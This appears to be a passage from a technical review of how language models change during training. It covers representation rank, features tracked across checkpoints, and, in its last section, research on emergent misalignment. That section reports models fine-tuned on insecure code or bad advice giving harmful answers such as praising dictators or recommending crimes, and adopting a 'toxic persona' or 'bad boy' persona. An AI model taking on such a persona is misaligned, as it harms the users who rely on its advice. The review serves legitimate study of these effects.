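Kulkarni and colleagues found that smaller batches and weaker weight decay lowered the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. They suggest that frequent tokens dominate the updates from small batches and push many tokens' output vectors in similar directions, an explanation that resembles Li and colleagues' account of uneven frequencies. Loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes, although rank kept rising with larger batches. The smallest models did best with weak weight decay, which gave them a low rank. Because the training settings affect both rank and loss, the two can be correlated without either causing the other.

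Kulkarni and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that a collapse in rank causes small models to get worse late in training. Pythia's 14-million-weight model gets worse at the same time as its effective rank drops sharply. They trained a model of the same size on the same data with nearly the same architecture, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another version, trained with small batches on fewer tokens, gradually reached a low rank with no rise in loss, so a low rank is not enough to cause the decline. They say a low rank isn't necessary either, but they show no model that declined while its rank stayed high.

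These results apply only indirectly to Li and colleagues' account. In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, the last-layer hidden states varied much less than the unembedding matrices and didn't explain the differences in performance. But Kulkarni and colleagues compared finished models with different settings, while Li and colleagues followed each model through its own training.

Cheng and colleagues first trained a model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic to predict the next step of a proof. They then replaced the embedding and unembedding matrices with random ones, kept the other weights and trained the model on web text as usual. During the compression phase, this model had a lower RankMe than models that had started with web text, nested brackets or sorting tasks.

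The logic model was also more accurate on 17 language tasks, averaging 87.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 for the ordinary model and 80.3 for the bracket model. Its perplexity was the same as the bracket model's, at 11.07. When the researchers set 40 per cent of its weights to zero, its accuracy fell by 14.4 per cent of its original value, compared with 24.7 per cent for the ordinary model.

This experiment comes closest to a causal test, but the logic training could have improved the model's skills and lowered its RankMe through separate mechanisms. Each condition also had only one full run. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with extra training reached 80 per cent, which favoured those models because it would have excluded any task that only the ordinary model learned.

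Their measurements show that weights and hidden states can change differently during training. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. In the attention weights, it dropped sharply early in training on web text and then gradually levelled off, without an expansion like the one in the hidden states.

Compression can also accompany a loss of ability. When the language model in the time-series study trained on its new data, the effective rank of its hidden states on text fell from about 165 to 25, and it became much worse at predicting text. Whether a lower rank is a good sign depends on which information the model keeps.

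### Fine-tuning, preferences and rewards

Li and colleagues also followed Tülu 3.1, an assistant built on Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, through three further stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model's own answers when they pass an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. RankMe rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during the third.

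Li and colleagues suspect that the expansion during supervised fine-tuning reflects memorised instructions and makes the model less robust. To examine this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from different pretraining checkpoints on a set of assistant conversations. With later checkpoints, the loss on new conversations from the same set fell, while the loss on a different set levelled off or rose slightly. The experiment varied the length of pretraining, so it doesn't show that the expansion during fine-tuning makes the model less robust.

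They also fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on the other set and had a language model judge the two copies' answers. The first copy's win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent with longer pretraining, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data. But when they compared copies trained on the first set with each other, those from later checkpoints did about as well as the one from the final checkpoint. The falling win rate may therefore partly reflect improvement in the second copy.

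The researchers explain the expansion under DPO by analogy with contrastive losses in image models, which have the same form as DPO's loss. Contrastive losses train a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones, and also increase the spread of its representations. The researchers attribute the same loss of robustness to DPO, but they ran behavioural tests only for supervised fine-tuning.

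After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the DPO model it started from when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the DPO model has a 10 per cent chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 1 per cent chance of solving another. RLVR raises the first chance to 50 per cent but lowers the second to zero. With 16 attempts at each problem, the DPO model solves 48 per cent of the two problems on average and the RLVR model solves 50 per cent. With 256 attempts, the DPO model solves 96 per cent, while the RLVR model still solves 50 per cent.

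Li and colleagues suggest that the fall in RankMe reflects this narrower range of solutions. The comparison comes from a single training recipe, in which RLVR was always the last stage. They computed RankMe from ordinary web text, so it doesn't measure how many approaches the model can take to a mathematics problem. Measuring the spread of hidden states across many attempts at the same problem, before and after RLVR, would test the explanation more directly.

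## Following individual features through pretraining

RankMe can rise because a model has formed new features or because it uses its old ones more evenly. To tell these apart, we need to follow individual features from one checkpoint to the next. This is hard because a feature's direction can change while its meaning stays the same.

### Recognising a feature that moves

Suppose an early checkpoint represents French text along (1, 0) and a later one along (0, 1). These directions have a cosine similarity of 0, so comparing them would suggest that the French feature had disappeared. If the later checkpoint uses (1, 0) for irregular plurals, the comparison would also wrongly match that feature to the earlier French one. Such changes can easily happen in training because the layers that read a feature can adapt to its new direction.

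Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint doesn't establish which features correspond across checkpoints, because each SAE lists its features in an arbitrary order and may divide the same concept differently. For example, one checkpoint's SAE may have a single French feature, while the next has separate features for French nouns and verbs. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) uses SAEs to find when semantic concepts appear across checkpoints, layers and model sizes, and reports clear thresholds in both training time and model size. Finding when a concept appears is easier than establishing that features from two SAEs are the same.

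### One list of features for several checkpoints

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns a single list of features for several checkpoints at once. It takes the hidden states $h_c$ that each checkpoint $c$ produces for the same token and computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c h_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_c = \sum_i a_i\, d_{i,c} + b_c$$

The function ReLU sets negative values to zero. All checkpoints share the activations $a_i$, but each has its own encoder $E_c$ and its own direction $d_{i,c}$ for every feature. Training minimises

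$$L = \sum_c \|h_c - \hat h_c\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i a_i \|d_{i,c}\|$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalises active features in proportion to their decoder norm $\|d_{i,c}\|$, the length of the feature's direction at each checkpoint. Here is what a crosscoder might learn from two checkpoints with hidden states of two numbers:

| Feature | Early direction | Late direction | Late share of the norms | History |
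|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | Persists and rotates |
| Irregular plurals | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | Appears |
| Words in "-ists" | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | Vanishes |

The early direction for irregular plurals shrinks to zero because the early checkpoint has no such feature. If that direction had a length of 0.5 and the feature had an activation of 2, the crosscoder would add a vector of length 1 to its reconstruction of a hidden state that doesn't contain it, and the penalty would increase by $\lambda$.

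Two directions count as the same feature if the same tokens activate them. A crosscoder can therefore easily follow a feature whose direction rotates, but it has more trouble with one whose meaning gradually changes.

### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, two or three checkpoints at a time. They chose checkpoints where the hidden states changed sharply or the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, such as continuing "The octopi" with "have" rather than "has". Pythia's accuracy rose from chance (about 50 per cent) at 128 million training tokens to above 90 per cent at 4 billion. They used those two Pythia checkpoints and the ones at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens.

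To measure how much a feature matters at each checkpoint, they use the quantity

$$m = \ln p(\text{wrong verb}) - \ln p(\text{right verb})$$

A feature's indirect effect is the amount by which $m$ rises when its activation is set to zero. If removing a feature changes the right verb's probability from 0.6 to 0.4 and the wrong verb's from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.81. The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total effect across checkpoints, using absolute values. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

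Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, then checked the estimates by removing the ten most important features one at a time. RelIE correlated with the measured effects at about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, while the relative decoder norms correlated at 0.79 and 0.84. The table gives the RelIE of some Pythia features.

| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
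|---|---|---|---|
| Words in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

They conclude that more abstract grammatical features replace detectors for specific tokens, and that this continues after accuracy has levelled off. The conclusion is more credible because the person who described the features didn't see their RelIE values.

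The shift towards grammar is a tendency, and the full lists contain many exceptions. In OLMo, a detector for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at the earliest of the three checkpoints, the reverse of the pattern in Pythia. Three of the seven features specific to OLMo's last checkpoint detect line breaks.

In the multilingual model BLOOM, features also tended to become more general. After 6 billion tokens of training, it had a main-verb detector that responded only to English, and by 341 billion tokens the most important features for different languages overlapped more. The overlap was greatest among languages in Latin script, while most of what Hindi shared with other languages was punctuation. But a plural-noun detector that covered six languages was already most important at 6 billion tokens.

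### When features form and turn

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 available before step 10,000. Some features already existed in the randomly initialised network. These weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and peaked in strength at various later times. Some formed abruptly and others gradually. The same turning point appeared in two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

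Most features that formed also lasted, remaining above a minimum strength in more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66 per cent) date from that step or later.

Ge and colleagues also report that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. The features then rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after the turn. The evidence for the slow rotation is convincing, but the sharp turn may not be a rotation. The measurement covers features that emerged during training and barely existed before step 1,000. The crosscoder still assigns them a short vector at those early checkpoints. If that vector is mostly noise, it will be nearly perpendicular to the later one, because two random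 directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03.

More complex features tended to peak later. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features were strongest, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order is clearer for sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. A few dozen of the most important features were enough on their own to preserve the verb's agreement with its subject, and removing them disrupted it.

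### Statistics first, then features?

Loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, although few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow others. Its predictions soon come close to these frequencies, and its loss approaches the lowest value that a model with only this knowledge could reach. The researchers propose that pretraining then changes from a statistical phase to a feature-learning phase.

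As further evidence, they measure how much of the hidden state each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

where $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. Three features of equal length at 120 degrees to each other, like those for French, LaTeX and dates in the earlier example, each score ⅔. Their total is 2, the number of dimensions. If all three pointed the same way, the total would be only 1. In both Pythia models the total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in the smaller one. Ge and colleagues think the initial features were compressed to make room for new ones.

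The division into two phases is too sharp if "statistics" includes those of longer sequences. During the expansion phase that Li and colleagues describe, Pythia was still learning these statistics while it formed features, and it may use some of those features to store the longer sequences.

### Do the dates match the geometric phases?

Li and colleagues' geometric phases cover the same Pythia models but are not tied to fixed training steps, so the comparison is only rough. The first two phases seem to fit, since total feature dimensionality falls and then rises, as RankMe does in the warm-up and expansion phases. Because the warm-up is short, step 1,000 is probably near the point where collapse turns into expansion.

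No known change in the features matches the start of compression. Ge and colleagues report no second turning point, and total dimensionality doesn't later fall as RankMe does. Bayazit and colleagues found many changes in Pythia-1B between 4 and 286 billion tokens, but this interval covers almost 99 per cent of training, so it could include most of the expansion as well as the compression.

The dates also need not match, because RankMe depends on how often and how strongly features are active, while total dimensionality depends only on their directions and decoder norms. For example, two perpendicular features with equal norms have a total dimensionality of 2, but RankMe will be close to 1 if the activation of one varies far more than that of the other. Compression could therefore happen without any feature forming or disappearing. Computing RankMe on the layers, texts and checkpoints that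 Ge and colleagues used would allow a proper comparison.

### False births and missing features

The crosscoder's penalty can make a shared feature look unique to one checkpoint. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 contributes a vector of length $s$ to the hidden state at some checkpoint. The decoder norm $n$ that minimises $(s-n)^2 + \lambda n$ is

$$n = \max\big(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\big)$$

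With $\lambda = 0.6$, true lengths of 1 and 0.25 give norms of 0.7 and 0. The feature then seems absent from the second checkpoint, though it has a quarter of its full strength there. This would also make features seem to form later and more suddenly than they do.

The crosscoder can also split one feature into several. A shared feature with a norm of 1 at two checkpoints has the same penalty as two separate features, each with a norm of 1 at a single checkpoint. Only the limited length of the list discourages splitting. Ge and colleagues describe it as rare, but it became more common with longer lists. In their largest crosscoder, three features responded to long repeated passages, each during a different period of training. From step 2,000 onwards, almost exactly one feature for this concept was active at each checkpoint, so the concept persisted even though different features represented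 it over time.

Ge and colleagues report that most of Pythia-6.9B's induction features appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000, although Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in Pythia models at around step 1,000. Splitting may explain the gap if the late features are refined versions of earlier ones.

To check whether decoder norms measure a feature's strength, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect each feature from the hidden states at each checkpoint. Larger norms went with lower probe errors (average correlation −0.87). This supports the general timeline, but the correlation varied between features, and the test used their smallest crosscoder, where we expect less splitting. One could find features that the crosscoder wrongly treats as absent by looking for cases where the probe works well but the norm is close to zero.

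Ge and colleagues also use a penalty that levels off for strong activations, which reduces the shrinkage of strong features. The penalty is still steepest near zero, so it can still shrink weak features. It might be better to replace it with a fixed limit on the number of active features, as some SAEs do. Such a limit doesn't push norms towards zero, and it discourages splitting because two separate features use up more of the limit than one shared feature.

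RelIE doesn't rely on norms, but it measures the effects of the same crosscoder features, so it can't correct a split. Bayazit and colleagues also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a feature with effects of 0.09 and 0.11 at two checkpoints would seem to matter at only one of them.

Some features are missing from the crosscoder's list. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's hidden states with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion, the last checkpoint. An increase of 0.54 means that the right token's probability typically falls to about 58 per cent of its original value. The final model predicts better to begin with, so its loss has more room to rise, but the crosscoder clearly misses much of what the model uses. A feature may also seem to vanish because the model now computes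 it after the layer under study.

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) keep only some components of the hidden states at each checkpoint, put the result back into the model and check whether this preserves its predictions. Across seven models, preserving the predictions required far fewer components than rebuilding the hidden states. If a crosscoder is trained to rebuild hidden states, many of its features may therefore hardly affect the output.

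### Which grammar comes first

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found evidence that models do not learn individual words first and grammatical classes later. They followed GPT-2 small through 450 checkpoints and compared its predictions after verbs of giving, as in "gave free burritos to the", and verbs of motion, as in "goes to the". Its predictions for the two classes separated about 50 steps before its predictions for verbs within a class, such as "give" and "sell", began to differ. For another pair of classes, both changes began at the same time. If the model had learned each verb separately, predictions within a class should have diverged first, as they did in a simple model that counted which words occurred with each verb.

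The 50-step lead is weak evidence that class-level behaviour comes first, because a statistical test can detect a small difference between classes before the average difference within a class visibly rises. But the results show that class-level behaviour can develop without the model first learning each verb. This is compatible with Bayazit and colleagues' early token detectors, since separate features for "give" and "sell" could lead to similar predictions.

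The order of learning was the same in three runs. Before step 100, the model began to distinguish verbs that need an object from those that don't, and the verb classes separated a few hundred steps into training. It learned relative clauses, such as "the person that Optimus spoke with", at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". Jian and Manning note that the order may reflect how common each construction is as well as how complex it is.

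Some of this learning happened before the features that Ge and colleagues dated had formed. Those features began to strengthen only around step 1,000, in a GPT-2 model from the same group of training runs. A model can learn the early distinction between verbs with and without objects from the statistics of neighbouring tokens alone, because the prediction comes directly after the verb. But it can't learn the verb classes this way, because "to the" always separates the verb from the prediction. Either the model learns more than these statistics in its first thousand steps, or the crosscoder misses weak early features.

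In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia's probabilities for correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books" and "I love book". The probabilities began to change by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, which fits the rise in verb agreement that Bayazit and colleagues found. By then the models favoured the correct form by a factor of about 30 to 35. The first change may reflect little more than word frequencies, because learning that "books" is a common word would also raise its probability.

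They also compared each word's vector with its final version and found that the vectors settled only after 100 billion tokens. They conclude that models learn word forms before meanings, but a model could have learned a word's meaning while its vector was still moving. If all the vectors rotated together, their similarity to the final versions would change while the relations between words stayed the same. Comparing the distances between word vectors within each checkpoint would be a better test of when the model learns what the words mean.

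## How narrow fine-tuning changes a model's general conduct

After pretraining, developers fine-tune models on much smaller sets of examples, and the effects can extend far beyond the subject of those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevented this.

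*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers to Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. In such studies, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. Rates are hard to compare between studies that use different questions or scoring models.

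### Fine-tuning with a single added direction

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so it is hard to tell which changes matter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrices and trains a small addition, called an adapter, to some of them:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The adapter can change the output of $W$ along at most $r$ directions. With $r = 1$, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so

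$$W'x = Wx + s\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

The adapter adds the same direction $b$ for every token, in an amount that depends on $a \cdot x$. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, this means training 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million. If $W$ writes to the residual stream, $b$ is a direction in the hidden state, so researchers can add or remove it like any other direction.

If $s = 1$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, the adapter adds (0, 3) to the output for the input (3, 1), and (0, 0.5) for the input (0.5, 2). If $a \cdot x$ were the same for every token, the adapter would add a constant vector. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to steering the model. A change learned from medical questions would then affect every other subject too.

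In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces the effect. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), reviewing the same work, also reports that a single rank-1 adapter was enough. Models with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while 99 per cent of their answers stayed coherent.

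### A sudden turn during training

A rank-1 adapter is also easy to follow through training. Let $v_t$ be $a$ or $b$ at step $t$. Turner and colleagues measured how sharply its path turns by comparing its positions five steps earlier and five steps later:

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

The value is −1 on a straight path, 0 at a right-angled turn and +1 if the path doubles back. For example, a vector that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) gives a value of 0.

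They found a sharp turn at one point in training, along with a spike in gradient size, and linked it to an abrupt change in behaviour. Comparing behaviour between checkpoints needs care because $b$ also grows longer during training, which increases its effect even if its direction stays the same.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with financial advice and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. They also saw a turn, at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. They then trained the model on good advice and on bad advice again. The path turned repeatedly in both phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This counts against using such turns as a sign of misalignment. However, the comparison at step 200 is weak because the turn comes from a run with a rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores come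 from a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

A turn could also reflect some other change in behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an analysis by Arnold and Lörch in which changes in alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour during such fine-tuning. Alignment declined last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

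Rao and colleagues' results also show that superficial features of the data, such as answer length, can greatly change the effect of fine-tuning. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign the model, and further training on bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again.

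### Do separate fine-tunes share a direction?

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues took the average hidden state over a model's misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction $v$ to the original model's hidden states made it misaligned. To remove the direction from a misaligned model, they subtracted each hidden state's component along it:

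$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. A direction taken from one model also made models trained on other datasets more aligned when removed from them.

The directions from separate fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the directions were similar because the training sets were so alike. In all of them, a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. They compared directions from a wider range of training data in two models with 32 billion weights.

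| Training sets compared | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | Qwen2.5 | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen2.5 | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 | −0.04 |

Changing only the format of the training examples also lowered the misalignment rate, by 52.5 per cent on average.

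Another experiment tested whether a direction transfers between formats. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28 per cent. The two directions are almost perpendicular, which explains why removing the second didn't help, but not why it more than tripled the rate. The insecure-code direction may carry information that the medical model needs to give harmless answers. Removing random directions would show how unusual the increase is.

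*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that different components could write the same direction in two models. Even finding the same attention heads at work in several fine-tuned models wouldn't show that the models share a mechanism, because a component shared by two circuits may do different things in each.

### Features that resemble characters

The difference between two averages has no obvious meaning, so Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for interpretable features. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from the middle layer's hidden states as the model processed pretraining text.

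Researchers ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent. Subtracting these directions from the fine-tuned models' activations made the models less misaligned.

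The most effective feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. In their main comparison, the increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

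They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens these features because a model playing such a character is more likely to give the wrong answers in the training data. The character also behaves badly in other situations, so the model does too. For example, strengthening a feature for sarcastic bad advice would make "never see a doctor" a more likely answer to a medical question, and "rob a bank" a more likely answer to a question about making money.

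When 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model still gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were bad.

No single feature explains everything the models did. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways.

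### Does the model take on a persona?

Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. Using the original model, they measured the distance between each test prompt's hidden state and the average hidden state of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They argue that a model that had simply become an evil character should behave badly on all prompts. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

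The models in that average differ widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the instruction could produce the same pattern. The −0.73 was also calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best-performing layer. Predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

The dependence on distance is compatible with persona features. A rank-1 adapter adds $b$ in proportion to $a \cdot x$, where $x$ is the hidden state. If training has made $a$ similar to the hidden states of medical questions, the adapter will add more of $b$ for questions that more closely resemble medical ones, so the same persona direction could be active to different degrees.

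Another difficulty is that misalignment can follow from training data that contain nothing harmful. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9 per cent of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. Such data might still suggest an odd or provocative character, but if a persona account can explain the results of every dataset afterwards, it also needs to predict results in advance.

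### A structure that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the hidden states had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, he kept the four main directions of difference. The sets for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

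Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random ones left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. Removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so either the finished model had other ways to produce it or the later removal was less effective. Blocking weight updates along the same directions had no effect, possibly because a model can learn to activate an existing direction without learning to write a new one.

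The directions could have formed in pretraining or in the training that turned Qwen into an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that similar directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B still changed the character of the finished assistant's answers, which supports an early origin. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features in four open models that could raise misalignment to as much as 62 per cent. They searched a million pretraining documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features came from such stories, but proving it would require retraining a model without those stories.

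### Why training doesn't find the narrow change

A model could fit a set of bad medical advice by learning to give bad advice only on medical questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed that this narrow solution exists. To obtain it, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{advice} + \lambda\, D_{KL}$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on subjects other than medicine. It is zero when the predictions are identical, so this term penalises changes outside medical questions.

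They then compared this narrow solution with the general one that ordinary training finds. For a weight change of the same size, the general solution fitted the bad advice better, and small disturbances to the weights damaged it less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) calls these two criteria efficiency and stability. The general solution's direction also had more influence on predictions for pretraining text. As in the efficiency account of grokking, training seems to favour the solution that fits the data best for a given size of weight change.

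However, the efficiency result follows partly from how the two solutions were trained. Ordinary training looks for the change that lowers the loss most, and the penalty rules out some possible changes, so we would expect the penalised solution to fit less well. The comparison confirms that the general change is more efficient but doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that the model already has a direction for bad conduct, while restricting that conduct to medicine requires an additional condition.

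Zhang and colleagues looked for less harmful solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training. None of their runs gave a clearly more aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with training favouring the general solution, but all the runs may have ended up near the same solution.

Removing what produces general misalignment can leave a model able to learn the narrow behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified a small set of weights involved in harmful answers on one subject and set them to zero before fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less general misalignment, even when the fine-tuning data concerned a different subject. In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, both the narrow behaviour and the general misalignment disappeared. The directions he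 removed may include those a model needs to act as a reckless adviser on any subject.

Timing also helps separate learning the narrow task from becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. At step 8 of 40, the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 were equally aligned, though the insecure-code version had already learned at least 93 per cent of its coding task. This share also averaged 93 per cent across the seven runs that became misaligned. They conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long.

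But they counted a checkpoint as safe if the difference in alignment wasn't statistically significant, so they could have missed a small change. The early rise in the toxic persona feature shows that internal changes can come before visible ones. Nadaf found that even the first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the security-course version. A first step on harmless conversations favoured them even more, so this early signal isn't specific to bad data.

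### Larger models, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to cause misalignment only in large models. Only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned with both random seeds, and these had 235 and 671 billion weights. Turner and colleagues found that bad advice affects smaller models more strongly than insecure code does, so there is no general size threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein's two largest affected models are both mixture-of-experts models, but tests of their answers can't show whether fine-tuning changed the experts, the routing or both.

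There is less evidence about the internals of large open models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised misalignment from zero to 40.7 per cent. Steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model reduced misalignment to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, depending on the method. The direction therefore still affected the fine-tuned model's behaviour, although steering along it reversed only about half of the increase.

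Full fine-tuning also produces misalignment, but it leaves no single vector $b$ to follow through training. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who used two other model sizes and a different fine-tuning method and also found that removing a persona direction during training reduced misalignment. In a 7-billion-weight model with full fine-tuning, however, steering away from the direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, with one run per condition. They suggest that the model learned to compensate for the steering.

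The main evidence from reinforcement learning is still a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training became more so. A reward contains much less information than a set of example answers, which suggests that training strengthened a representation of bad conduct the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

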